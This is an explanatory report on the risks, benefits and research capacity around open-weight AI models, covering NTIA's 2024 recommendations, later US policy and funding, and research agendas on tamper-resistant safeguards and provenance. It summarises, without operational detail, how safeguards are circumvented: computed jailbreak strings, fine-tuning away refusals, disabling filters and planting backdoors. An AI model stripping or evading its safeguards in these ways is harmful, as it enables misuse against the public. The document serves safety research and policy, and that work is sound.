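# Building the capacity to research the risks and benefits of open-source AI: funding, training and infrastructure

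## Why open-weight models need research capacity of their own

An AI model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets their values, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify; examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a fully open model also releases the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays under its developer's control, and outsiders can use it only through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests.

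People often call every downloadable model "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code, and some come with restrictive licences. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other large language models on the model's outputs (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, sets out seven levels of access between fully closed and fully open. For research, the largest differences lie between the three kinds of release defined above.

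| What a researcher can do | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and study the replies | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the model's internal workings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain or modify it | Sometimes, through an API | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a behaviour to its training data | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Repeat the original training | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

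Closed models limit even research that only requires prompting. Companies retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them, and their safety filters rule out some experiments. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that needed a model without filters because it wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic posts.

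Access to weights removes those obstacles and makes other research possible. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so the study exposed a flaw in those models as well, but it also gave attackers the method.

A model's weights do not show where a behaviour came from, so researchers also need the training data. They have to compare the model with the data to find out whether it amplifies a bias in the data, or whether a high test score reflects ability or only the presence of the test questions in the training set. Attributing a behaviour to particular training examples also requires the data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes methods for doing this and suggests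 that they could help developers find the material behind a dangerous ability.

### What makes the risks hard to manage

A company that serves a closed model can add filters that block harmful requests and replies. It can ship the same filters with an open-weight model, but the person running the model can switch them off. Seger and colleagues report that users could disable the filters on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code.

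Safeguards inside the weights are only slightly harder to remove. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can tamper with it by training the refusals back out or training new harmful abilities in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defences that outside teams have attacked held for only several hundred steps of hostile training. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to break. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, warns that further training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

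Developers also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testing showed that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

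When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer cannot see how they use it and cannot spot patterns of abuse or close an account. Researchers have no central log of use to study. Hosting companies can see which models their customers run, so some monitoring is possible if they cooperate. Several people or organizations in different countries may retrain a model or merge it with another before it reaches a user. Any of them can introduce a flaw or a backdoor, and it is hard to establish who is responsible after an accident.

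Testing an open-weight model's safety with prompts shows only how it behaves as released. To learn how dangerous it could become, a tester has to retrain it, as an abuser would, and measure the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names audits with this kind of full access and the filtering of training data as the two most important techniques available.

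Tse and colleagues leave loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) off their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They also note that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. The same barrier keeps university laboratories that lack the computing power from running or retraining these models for research.

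### What openness offers in return

The properties that make open-weight models hard to control also make them useful. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. A scientist can keep a copy and rerun an experiment years later. When DeepSeek released R1, safety researchers outside the large companies could examine the internals of a model close to the frontier. Researchers have also used open models in work on watermarking, privacy, medicine and the internal mechanisms behind particular behaviours.

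Open weights save researchers the large cost of training a model. Training the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor), which Kapoor and colleagues estimate would cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud rates. Researchers who download the weights pay none of this. Open weights also widen participation, because developers can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, as one team did for Thai.

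The claim that open weights increase competition is less certain. Free weights let small firms build products without training a model first, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the weights reduce concentration in the market for chips and computing. They also found that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented, so the benefits need research too.

### Marginal risk and the early debate

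In November 2023, Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable AI models would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". Openness has served ordinary software well, they wrote, because it helps defenders find bugs, which a patch then fixes. They argued that flaws in AI models take longer to find, fixes are often partial, and users need not install them, while attackers can remove the safeguards. They suggested that developers could pursue many of the goals of open-sourcing by releasing a model in stages or giving vetted researchers supervised access.

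Three months later, Kapoor and colleagues argued for assessing a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. For example, an open-weight model can write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing their passwords. But criminals wrote such emails long before these models existed, and spam filters catch many of them whoever the author is. The marginal risk is the extra harm the model causes despite these defences, which may be far less than the number of emails it could write would suggest.

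To estimate marginal risk, an analyst has to identify the threat, establish how much of the risk already existed and what defences were in place, look for evidence of added harm, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks. They stressed that the incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong. Their own preliminary analysis found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, and little from automated searches for software vulnerabilities.

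That second conclusion shows how quickly such findings go out of date. By 2026, according to the Singapore Consensus, developers of leading closed models had rated those models a "High" risk for cyber and biological misuse, and open-weight models were only months behind.

The baseline for judging a new model's risk also moves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open and closed models already available before releasing it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this makes the standard a moving target, which the company sets for itself without outside oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable total. If ten releases in a row each raised the likelihood of some harm by 5 percent over the one before, each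 increase would look minor, but the tenth would leave the likelihood 63 percent above where it began.

The two papers differ mainly on what to do before the evidence is available. Seger and colleagues were concerned with future models, where a mistake could not be undone, while Kapoor and colleagues asked what anyone had demonstrated about the models then available. They were closer on capacity. Seger and colleagues wanted governments to build the means to oversee open models, and Kapoor and colleagues wanted public funders to pay for risk research independent of developers. Seger and several of Kapoor's co-authors later signed the paper by Casper and colleagues.

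The political argument over release continues. By August 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred others had signed an open letter in favour of open weights, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recounts. That same month, MacCarthy (2026) complained in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently left such models out. Somebody has to study the weights already in circulation, because they will remain there whatever governments decide about future releases.

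### The five parts of capacity

Research capacity is the ability to keep studying the risks and benefits of open-weight models, rather than the budget for a single study. It consists of money, trained people, computing power, access to models and data, and lasting institutions.

Research on open-weight models needs funding, and the source matters because a developer's grant may reflect the developer's interests. It also needs skilled people, who are scarcer than the weights. Seger and colleagues estimate that someone who has taken a graduate-level course in machine learning can retrain an open model, but that experience helps when a training run goes wrong, which happens often. Judging whether the retrained model is dangerous may also require a biologist or a security specialist.

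Tampering tests take a lot of computing power because an attacker has many choices. Testing every combination of five learning rates, four training lengths, five datasets and three methods would already take 300 separate runs on one model. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, and nobody yet knows which runs a tester can safely skip.

Open weights alone do not give researchers all the access they need. The training data usually stays private, and studying marginal risk requires access to closed models for comparison. The law can also hinder research. Some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a research safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal or technical action against good-faith safety testing.

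Research on open-weight models needs lasting institutions because new models appear constantly, potentially thousands a day on the hosting site Hugging Face alone. If a team disbands after publishing its paper, nobody is left to rerun the tests on next month's release. Funding, training and infrastructure also depend on each other, since a grant of computing time does little for a university where nobody can use it.

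### Why the market undersupplies this research

Published safety research is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be made to pay for it. A method that made weights harder to tamper with would help every developer, including those that had spent nothing on it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to find it.

Even a company that charges for its model has this problem in a milder form. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to competing firms and can spend money on making the model safer. The firms bear the cost of accidents, so a safer model is worth more to them, and the provider recovers part of that value through its fee. With a flat subscription, the fee above running costs comes to

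fee = φ × S

where S is what a firm gains from using the model and φ, between 0 and 1, is the provider's bargaining power. At φ = 0.5 the provider bears the whole cost of a safety improvement and collects half of the gain to each customer. It may therefore invest too little. Competing firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but in the model each firm's spending protects only itself.

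Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and leaves open-weight models to future work, but the implication for those models is fairly clear. A developer that gives its weights away collects no fee from those who download them, so it loses this reward for safety. Other rewards remain, such as reputation or income from a hosted version of the same model. Competition can also lead firms to spend more on research to take customers from each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) weighs this effect against the losses from spillovers, and adds that if safety is less profitable than other investments, the advantage of being first to market could reduce spending on safety.

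Developers' published documentation is consistent with weak incentives. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six sets of documentation mentioned filtering or curating data for safety. One, for gpt-oss, reported tests under tampering, and none mentioned training to resist it. Developers may have done such work without reporting it, but other researchers cannot check or reuse unpublished tests.

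## The 2024 US report that recommended building capacity instead of restricting models

Developers have weak incentives to pay for this research, so much of it is left to governments. A 2024 US government report advised against restricting open-weight models for now. It recommended that the government build the capacity to study them, so that it could respond if the risks grew.

The report resulted from Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, and then to advise the President on their risks and benefits and on possible rules. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, ran the consultation and wrote the report.

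The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". These have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), work across many kinds of task, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples include helping non-experts make a biological weapon and automating cyberattacks. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

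NTIA requested public comment on 26 February 2024 in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It asked how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and what that would cost. People had thirty days to reply, and NTIA received 332 comments. It also held two public events and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July 2024.

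### Three options

NTIA compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restrictions could range from a ban on publishing certain weights to export controls, licences or a staged release. Supporters argued that limits on models trained on biological data, for example, could make biological weapons harder to design or obtain, and that restrictions would make it harder for rival countries to build on American work. NTIA warned that restrictions would slow safety research that depends on weights, and could drive investment and skilled people abroad. They might also fail to prevent some harms, because people already made sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, with models far smaller than the order's definition covered. If other countries kept publishing weights,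 the risk would remain whatever the United States did.

A hands-off policy would burden developers least. The government could go further and promote open models through subsidies or its own purchasing, which might help academics regain ground in a field that companies dominated. NTIA objected mainly that this policy would limit the government's ability to understand new risks or prepare for them.

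NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would have made it harder to gather better evidence, since researchers learn about these models largely by using them. Monitoring let that research continue and kept open the option of restricting some future class of models. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described its advice as support for making such models widely available, which goes further in favor of open models than the report's finding on the evidence.

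The choice relied on the government being able to monitor the risks and deal with them. NTIA wrote that the government could not yet do this effectively for many of the risks, and it made building that capacity a large part of its advice. It expected monitoring across many sectors to need significant investment, but gave no figure in its recommendations. It also warned that a badly run programme could drain public money without reducing the risks much.

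### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

The first of the three steps in NTIA's programme is to collect evidence, much of it from closed models. The most capable closed models show what open-weight models will probably be able to do later, so NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of them, and to require audits where it had the authority. Independent researchers would also get access to some closed models. For open-weight models, the government would decide which ones needed testing before release and publish as many of the results as it could.

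Government agencies would also do their own research. The Department of Energy, for example, planned to use its supercomputers to study the models' risks. NTIA wanted this work to cover privacy, law and the effects of AI on human behaviour as well as technical questions. Outside researchers would study risks, benefits and safeguards using federal grants or computing time from programmes such as the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared computing service that was just starting at the time.

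To organise the evidence, the government would keep a portfolio of specific risks that future open-weight models might pose, including unlikely ones. Each entry would include at least one leading indicator (a measurement that gives warning before the harm occurs), a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well AI agents manipulate the world outside the computer, or social, such as how widely people have adopted a system.

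The second step is to evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with their thresholds. NTIA also wanted the government to track the policymaking runway, which is the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and in open-weight ones. During that time, officials can study the capability in a closed model, whose developer can still withdraw it or limit its use. Once a model with the capability has been published, it may be impossible to remove from circulation, so a restriction on weights works best before the runway ends.

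Officials also have to decide which models to watch, and NTIA used two of Meta's models to show that size alone is a poor guide. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell outside the order's definition, yet on a number of tests it beat Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and met the definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including training data, measured performance and the number of people using a model. Judging the evidence would take social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts as well as technical staff, and NTIA urged the government to hire all of them.

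The third step is to act, but only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The strongest response is to stop a developer from distributing a model at all. A milder one is to keep the weights private and let people use the model only on a company's servers. NTIA thought that in many cases the most effective response would not restrict the weights. For instance, the government could control dangerous materials or encourage better filters against fraudulent email.

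### A worked example

An appendix to the report applies these steps to one risk, which is that AI models let more people inside the United States make a weapon. It uses two indicators: how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials. To measure them, specialists would test leading open and closed models and judge how much the model added. The pair of results points to a cell in a grid of possible responses:

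| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Materials or retraining |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models or materials | Materials |
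| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for particular classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the physical ingredients. "Retraining" means security controls on customers who retrain a closed model through its API with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical.

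Suppose people need a doctorate to make the weapon, even with help from existing models, and the materials come from lightly regulated suppliers. The grid's recommended response is to do nothing. Then a new closed model helps enough that a master's degree is sufficient. That crosses a threshold, and the responsible agency should consider restricting either models or materials. If it chooses materials and regulates them heavily, the risk moves to the bottom row, where the recommended response is again to do nothing. The open-weight models stay available, and the agency gains time. If a later model gives a hobbyist the same help, the only response left in that row is to restrict models.

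NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the real thresholds. Most cells list two or three responses with no rule for choosing between them, and the grid does not define how much help from a model counts as enabling someone, so specialists would have to settle both. If they first find the dangerous ability in a model whose weights are already public, restricting it would be too late to stop people from downloading it.

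### Whether the runway is long enough

NTIA's case for waiting is that the government will know more later. That only helps if the knowledge arrives while the government can still use it. For a restriction on weights, the condition is

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < runway

where each time is in months and the clock starts when a closed model gains the capability. Imagine that officials take two months to notice a new capability, three to judge it and three more to put a restriction in place. With a runway of twelve months they finish four months early. With a runway of six they are two months late, and people have already downloaded the weights.

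NTIA published its report nine months after the executive order, and the report only gave advice, which gives a rough idea of how fast the government moves. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that by July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NTIA, which had to start from nothing and consult the public. Fixing thresholds and responses in advance is meant to speed up decisions, but officials would still have to agree on those thresholds before they needed them, and a new restriction might require an act of Congress.

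Even a government that acts quickly could fail in two ways. A specialised model, such as one for designing proteins, might gain a dangerous ability before any leading closed model does, leaving no time to prepare. A dangerous model might also come from abroad. Hedlin observes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and an American ban on publishing weights would not bind their developers.

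The condition matters less for responses that do not involve the weights. Rules on materials and better defences against cyberattacks still help after a model is released, whatever country it came from. A longer runway gives more time to prepare them, but they remain useful after it ends. Some legal tools may also still work after developers publish the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can, though only at the right chokepoints.

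### Objections from both sides

People who wanted restrictions could fairly object that NTIA put the burden of proof on them by asking for "significant evidence of risk" before any limit on access. NTIA itself acknowledged that, without better research and monitoring, its approach might produce that evidence only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model. Seger and colleagues had warned that nobody could undo such a release. NTIA's report gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take it down.

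NTIA argued that restricting models also does damage, because it reduces what researchers can find out. This is a strong argument against a broad ban, but a weaker one against a short delay for one unusually capable model while selected researchers study its weights. NTIA listed staged release and access for vetted researchers among its possible restrictions, and said that narrow limits might do less damage than broad ones.

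Some commenters who wanted no restrictions argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. NTIA expected fewer legal problems for a rule based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, than for one based on what it expresses. Monitoring also burdens developers, because reporting requirements would be hardest on small companies and compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets.

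### What the next administration kept

The report advised the President and was not binding. Some of the measures it relied on came from the executive order, which required certain developers to give the government their safety test results and began a drive to hire AI specialists. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Three days after taking office, he signed another that called for a national AI plan. His advisers wrote the plan over the next 180 days, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

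The plan came out on 23 July 2025 and backed open-weight models more firmly than NTIA had. Its text, in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), says that these models help start-ups, organisations with sensitive data and academic researchers. It also says they have "geostrategic value", because models built on American values could become global standards. The plan calls on the government to support open models, but leaves the decision to release one to the developer.

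The plan's section on open models makes five recommendations. Two would expand the NAIRR pilot and give it a permanent operating base. Another would create a financial market for computing power, so that academics and start-ups could buy it without signing long contracts. The fourth is a new national strategy for AI research. Under the last, NTIA would bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out that NTIA also ran the public consultation under Biden. The section contains no risk portfolio, thresholds or provision for restricting weights.

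Other parts of the plan are closer to the 2024 report. The plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, evaluate leading models for national security risks, and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers. It also proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling AI models, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It repeats the reasoning behind the runway, though not the term, by describing risks in the best American models as "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

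These were still recommendations. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on testing that gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily. The White House showed companies the details in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the details, that open-weight models would be exempt. Xinhua added that such models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

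Testing closed models first fits NTIA's method, because officials learn early what open-weight models may soon be able to do. Early access also shortens the time it takes to detect a new capability. The framework has a kind of threshold, since it covers closed models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, although Xinhua noted that companies and the White House might disagree about which models qualify. But NTIA had also wanted pre-release tests for some open-weight models, with public results where possible. The government had still not published the framework by October, when Conner (2026) described in *The Many Open Questions* how much about its coverage remained unclear.

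### What Congress had paid for by late 2026

Congress funded testing inside government separately, giving CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That has to cover all of CAISI's work, on both closed and open models, and is less than twice what Kapoor and colleagues estimated it cost to train the Llama 2 family once. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $1.847 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee says $1.25 billion of this supports research in fields ranging from AI to carbon dioxide removal.

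In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to make CAISI permanent in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation sets how much Congress may provide, but a separate spending law has to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said $20 million was not enough and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee voted 29 to 0 for a second bill to make NAIRR permanent.

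Funding for outside research was under pressure at the same time. The administration requested 31.3 percent less for the science agencies in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. These agencies include the National Science Foundation, which runs the NAIRR pilot. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government pledged $5 billion in July 2026 to increase the use of AI in science. That is, however, a different purpose from studying the risks of AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* backed AI research at the National Science Foundation and NIST as one of several fields the committee wanted to support.

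## Two research agendas and what they would require

Funders of research on open-weight models must choose which questions to support. Two groups of researchers have published lists, which overlap surprisingly little. Casper and colleagues want safeguards that hold up against someone trying to remove them. A group convened by Columbia University and the software nonprofit Mozilla in San Francisco in November 2024 wants shared tools for developers who are trying to build safe products.

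### Sixteen open problems

In a paper first posted in September 2025, Casper and colleagues include a safeguard only if it matters especially for open-weight models and users cannot easily switch it off, which rules out the filters that companies put around their chatbots. The remaining work falls into five areas, ordered from a model's training data to its spread after release. They give no budget, but the problems roughly indicate what resources the research would need.

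| Area | Open problems | Main resources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data | Pretraining runs |
| Tamper-resistant training | Unlearning that lasts; teaching models false beliefs about dangerous procedures; stopping models from using harmful material they look up | Domain experts and independent attackers |
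| Tampering evaluations | Common benchmarks; which modifications reveal the worst case; which attacks and defences matter; how to test thousands of models | Large batches of test runs |
| Staged deployment | Theft of the withheld part of a model; the cost and speed of split models; hardware locks and encryption | Large models, servers and developers' cooperation |
| Model provenance | Watermarks that survive modification; tracing a model's ancestry; proving how a developer trained a model | Hosting platforms' data |

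Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a language model learns most of what it knows from a huge body of text. If a developer filters dangerous material out of that text, an attacker who later tampers with the model has less dangerous knowledge to recover. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, filtering was far more effective against tampering than defences added after training. But according to Casper and colleagues, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, while filtering out toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss had little effect. Developers often do not report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the topic or the method explains a failure.

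To settle the question, a team would need models that differ only in their training data. Comparing four kinds of harm at three model sizes would take 15 pretraining runs, because each size needs one unfiltered model and four filtered ones. The team may also not notice a bad filter until the end of a long run, and then it has to start again. Hacking is an especially difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

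Work on tamper-resistant training starts with a model that already has dangerous knowledge and tries to remove it through further training, called unlearning. Outside teams keep breaking unlearning methods much sooner than the inventors' own tests suggest, possibly because each method trains the model to resist a narrow class of attacks and the attacker can pick another. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or starting the defence during pretraining. Researchers could also study models that never learned a topic, to see how a network that lacks the knowledge differs internally, and then train other models towards that state. The more durable methods so far tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency, and some knowledge may be impossible to remove with later training.

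This research needs less computing power than pretraining but more people. The inventors of a defence are poor judges of it, so a separate team has to attack it. Biologists or chemists have to check that the dangerous knowledge is gone and that related useful knowledge remains. Training a model on false information about dangerous procedures would need these specialists even more, to make sure that the false version is convincing but does not work. Even a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can look it up, and no defence against this yet survives tampering.

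### Testing, releasing and tracing models

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss illustrate what a thorough tampering evaluation takes. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assembled tasks related to biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used exercises like those in hacking competitions. The retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. A university repeating this would need computing power, people who can write the tasks, and access to closed models for comparison.

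Casper and colleagues want to test thousands of models. At 300 runs per model, testing 1,000 models would take 300,000 runs. They suggest combining the tests with methods for tracing where models come from. A hosting platform could then test the ancestor of a family thoroughly and give its descendants a shorter check, though it might miss a descendant that somebody had deliberately made dangerous. Testers also need to examine the effects of merging two models or compressing one, because both can weaken safeguards and most studies of tamper resistance concentrate on retraining.

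Staged deployment gives a developer time to watch how people use a model before publishing all its weights. The simplest form is a trial with selected users. Casper and colleagues concentrate on split deployment, a technical form in which part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest stays on the developer's server. This fails if users can reconstruct the missing part from what the server sends back. They can do so easily when the model is small and little of it is hidden, but nobody knows how quickly the effort required grows with the size of the model and the share withheld, or how it depends on where the developer splits the model.

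To find out, researchers would have to split several large models at different points and let attackers try a range of methods on each. They could use public models and treat part of the weights as secret, so they wouldn't have to ask a developer for an unreleased model. Split models are also slow, because the two parts have to exchange data for each piece of text they generate. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, is further from practical use. Current systems handle tens of millions of parameters, and a model with 100 billion is at least a thousand times larger.

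Provenance research is about working out what a model is and what people have done to it since its release. Researchers can already compare two sets of weights and judge whether one model descends from the other. The difficulty is the number of pairs. Among n models there are

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs, so 10,000 models make almost 50 million. If users upload another 1,000 the next day, that adds more than 10 million comparisons. Most methods also assume that a model has one parent, although people often merge several. A developer can train a new model on the outputs of an old one as well, and the two may then have entirely different structures. Casper and colleagues see promise in a newer method that infers ancestry from a model's behaviour alone.

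Watermarks, identifying patterns hidden in a model's weights or behaviour, would make tracing easier, but routine changes such as compression or retraining can erase them. The UK AI Security Institute compares provenance methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It expects the main obstacle to be getting the methods built into the platforms that distribute models. A grant can pay for the algorithm, but only a platform such as Hugging Face can run it on every upload or share records of who downloads what. One of Casper's co-authors works at Hugging Face, which may help.

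### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of ten model families, which they chose using Hugging Face's download counts from 15 October 2025. They took the most downloaded model from each of the ten most downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year. This stopped one prolific developer from filling the list, but it also gave the ten models equal weight although some have far more users than others.

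Of the six that mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 covered it in no more than three sentences. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 had a paragraph each, and IBM's Granite 3.3 had a whole section. Some of these passages were about data used late in training, and curating that data may do less to stop tampering than filtering the pretraining data. Beyond data curation, the only work that any of the ten reported was OpenAI's tampering evaluation. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance, and four, including DeepSeek-R1, mentioned nothing in any of the five areas.

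Developers marked "No mention" may still have worked on safeguards, and some may have found no method good enough to use. Several developers had also published separate safety filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which the survey left out because users can switch them off. The survey measured what developers disclosed, not whether their safeguards worked. A second group of models, image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, had similar results. The documentation of two of them, FLUX and Wan2.x, mentioned filtering for safety.

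In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the new model was much better at hacking even after the removal. This fits the suspicion that hacking skill is hard to separate from general programming skill.

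Moonshot's disclosure was unusually frank, but it has limits as evidence. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company published a launch post, not a technical report, and that the new model has the same base as the old one and differs mainly in its later training. The removal therefore probably left intact what the base model had learned about hacking during pretraining. Moonshot first offered the model through its apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November. Until it released them, outsiders could test the model's behaviour but not the effects of tampering with it.

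Thinking Machines, another AI company, addressed staged release, which none of the ten models' documentation had covered. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safety testing of the company's Inkling models and research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. The company proposes to choose at each step the most open form of release that the evidence supports. Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 had covered none of the five areas, but the company has since helped write Tse and colleagues' risk framework.

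These examples make the 2025 survey look somewhat dated, but they do not replace it, because developers who publish long posts about safety are not a typical sample. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026), a review of open-weight models, still found that safety practices differed widely between developers and that there was no common standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model.

### Openness as a means to safety

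The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, after a working group of twelve had spent six weeks preparing for it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) sets out the results, which also contributed to the French government's AI Action Summit the following February.

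The organisers had already called openness "an antidote not a poison" in an open letter of October 2023, which more than 1,800 people signed. The paper's co-authors include staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open models, as well as academics and campaigners who have criticised the industry. This background helps explain why the authors ask how to make open models safer to use and spend little time on whether to release them, though it does not make the agenda wrong.

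François and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole product at least as much as on the model inside it. The same model may be acceptable in a classroom and dangerous in a clinic. They focus on well-meaning developers who build applications on open models. These developers have to find, compare and install filters themselves, whereas most closed models come through an API with some filters already in place. The paper doesn't cover skilled attackers, and it discusses pretraining only in relation to removing child sexual abuse material from image datasets.

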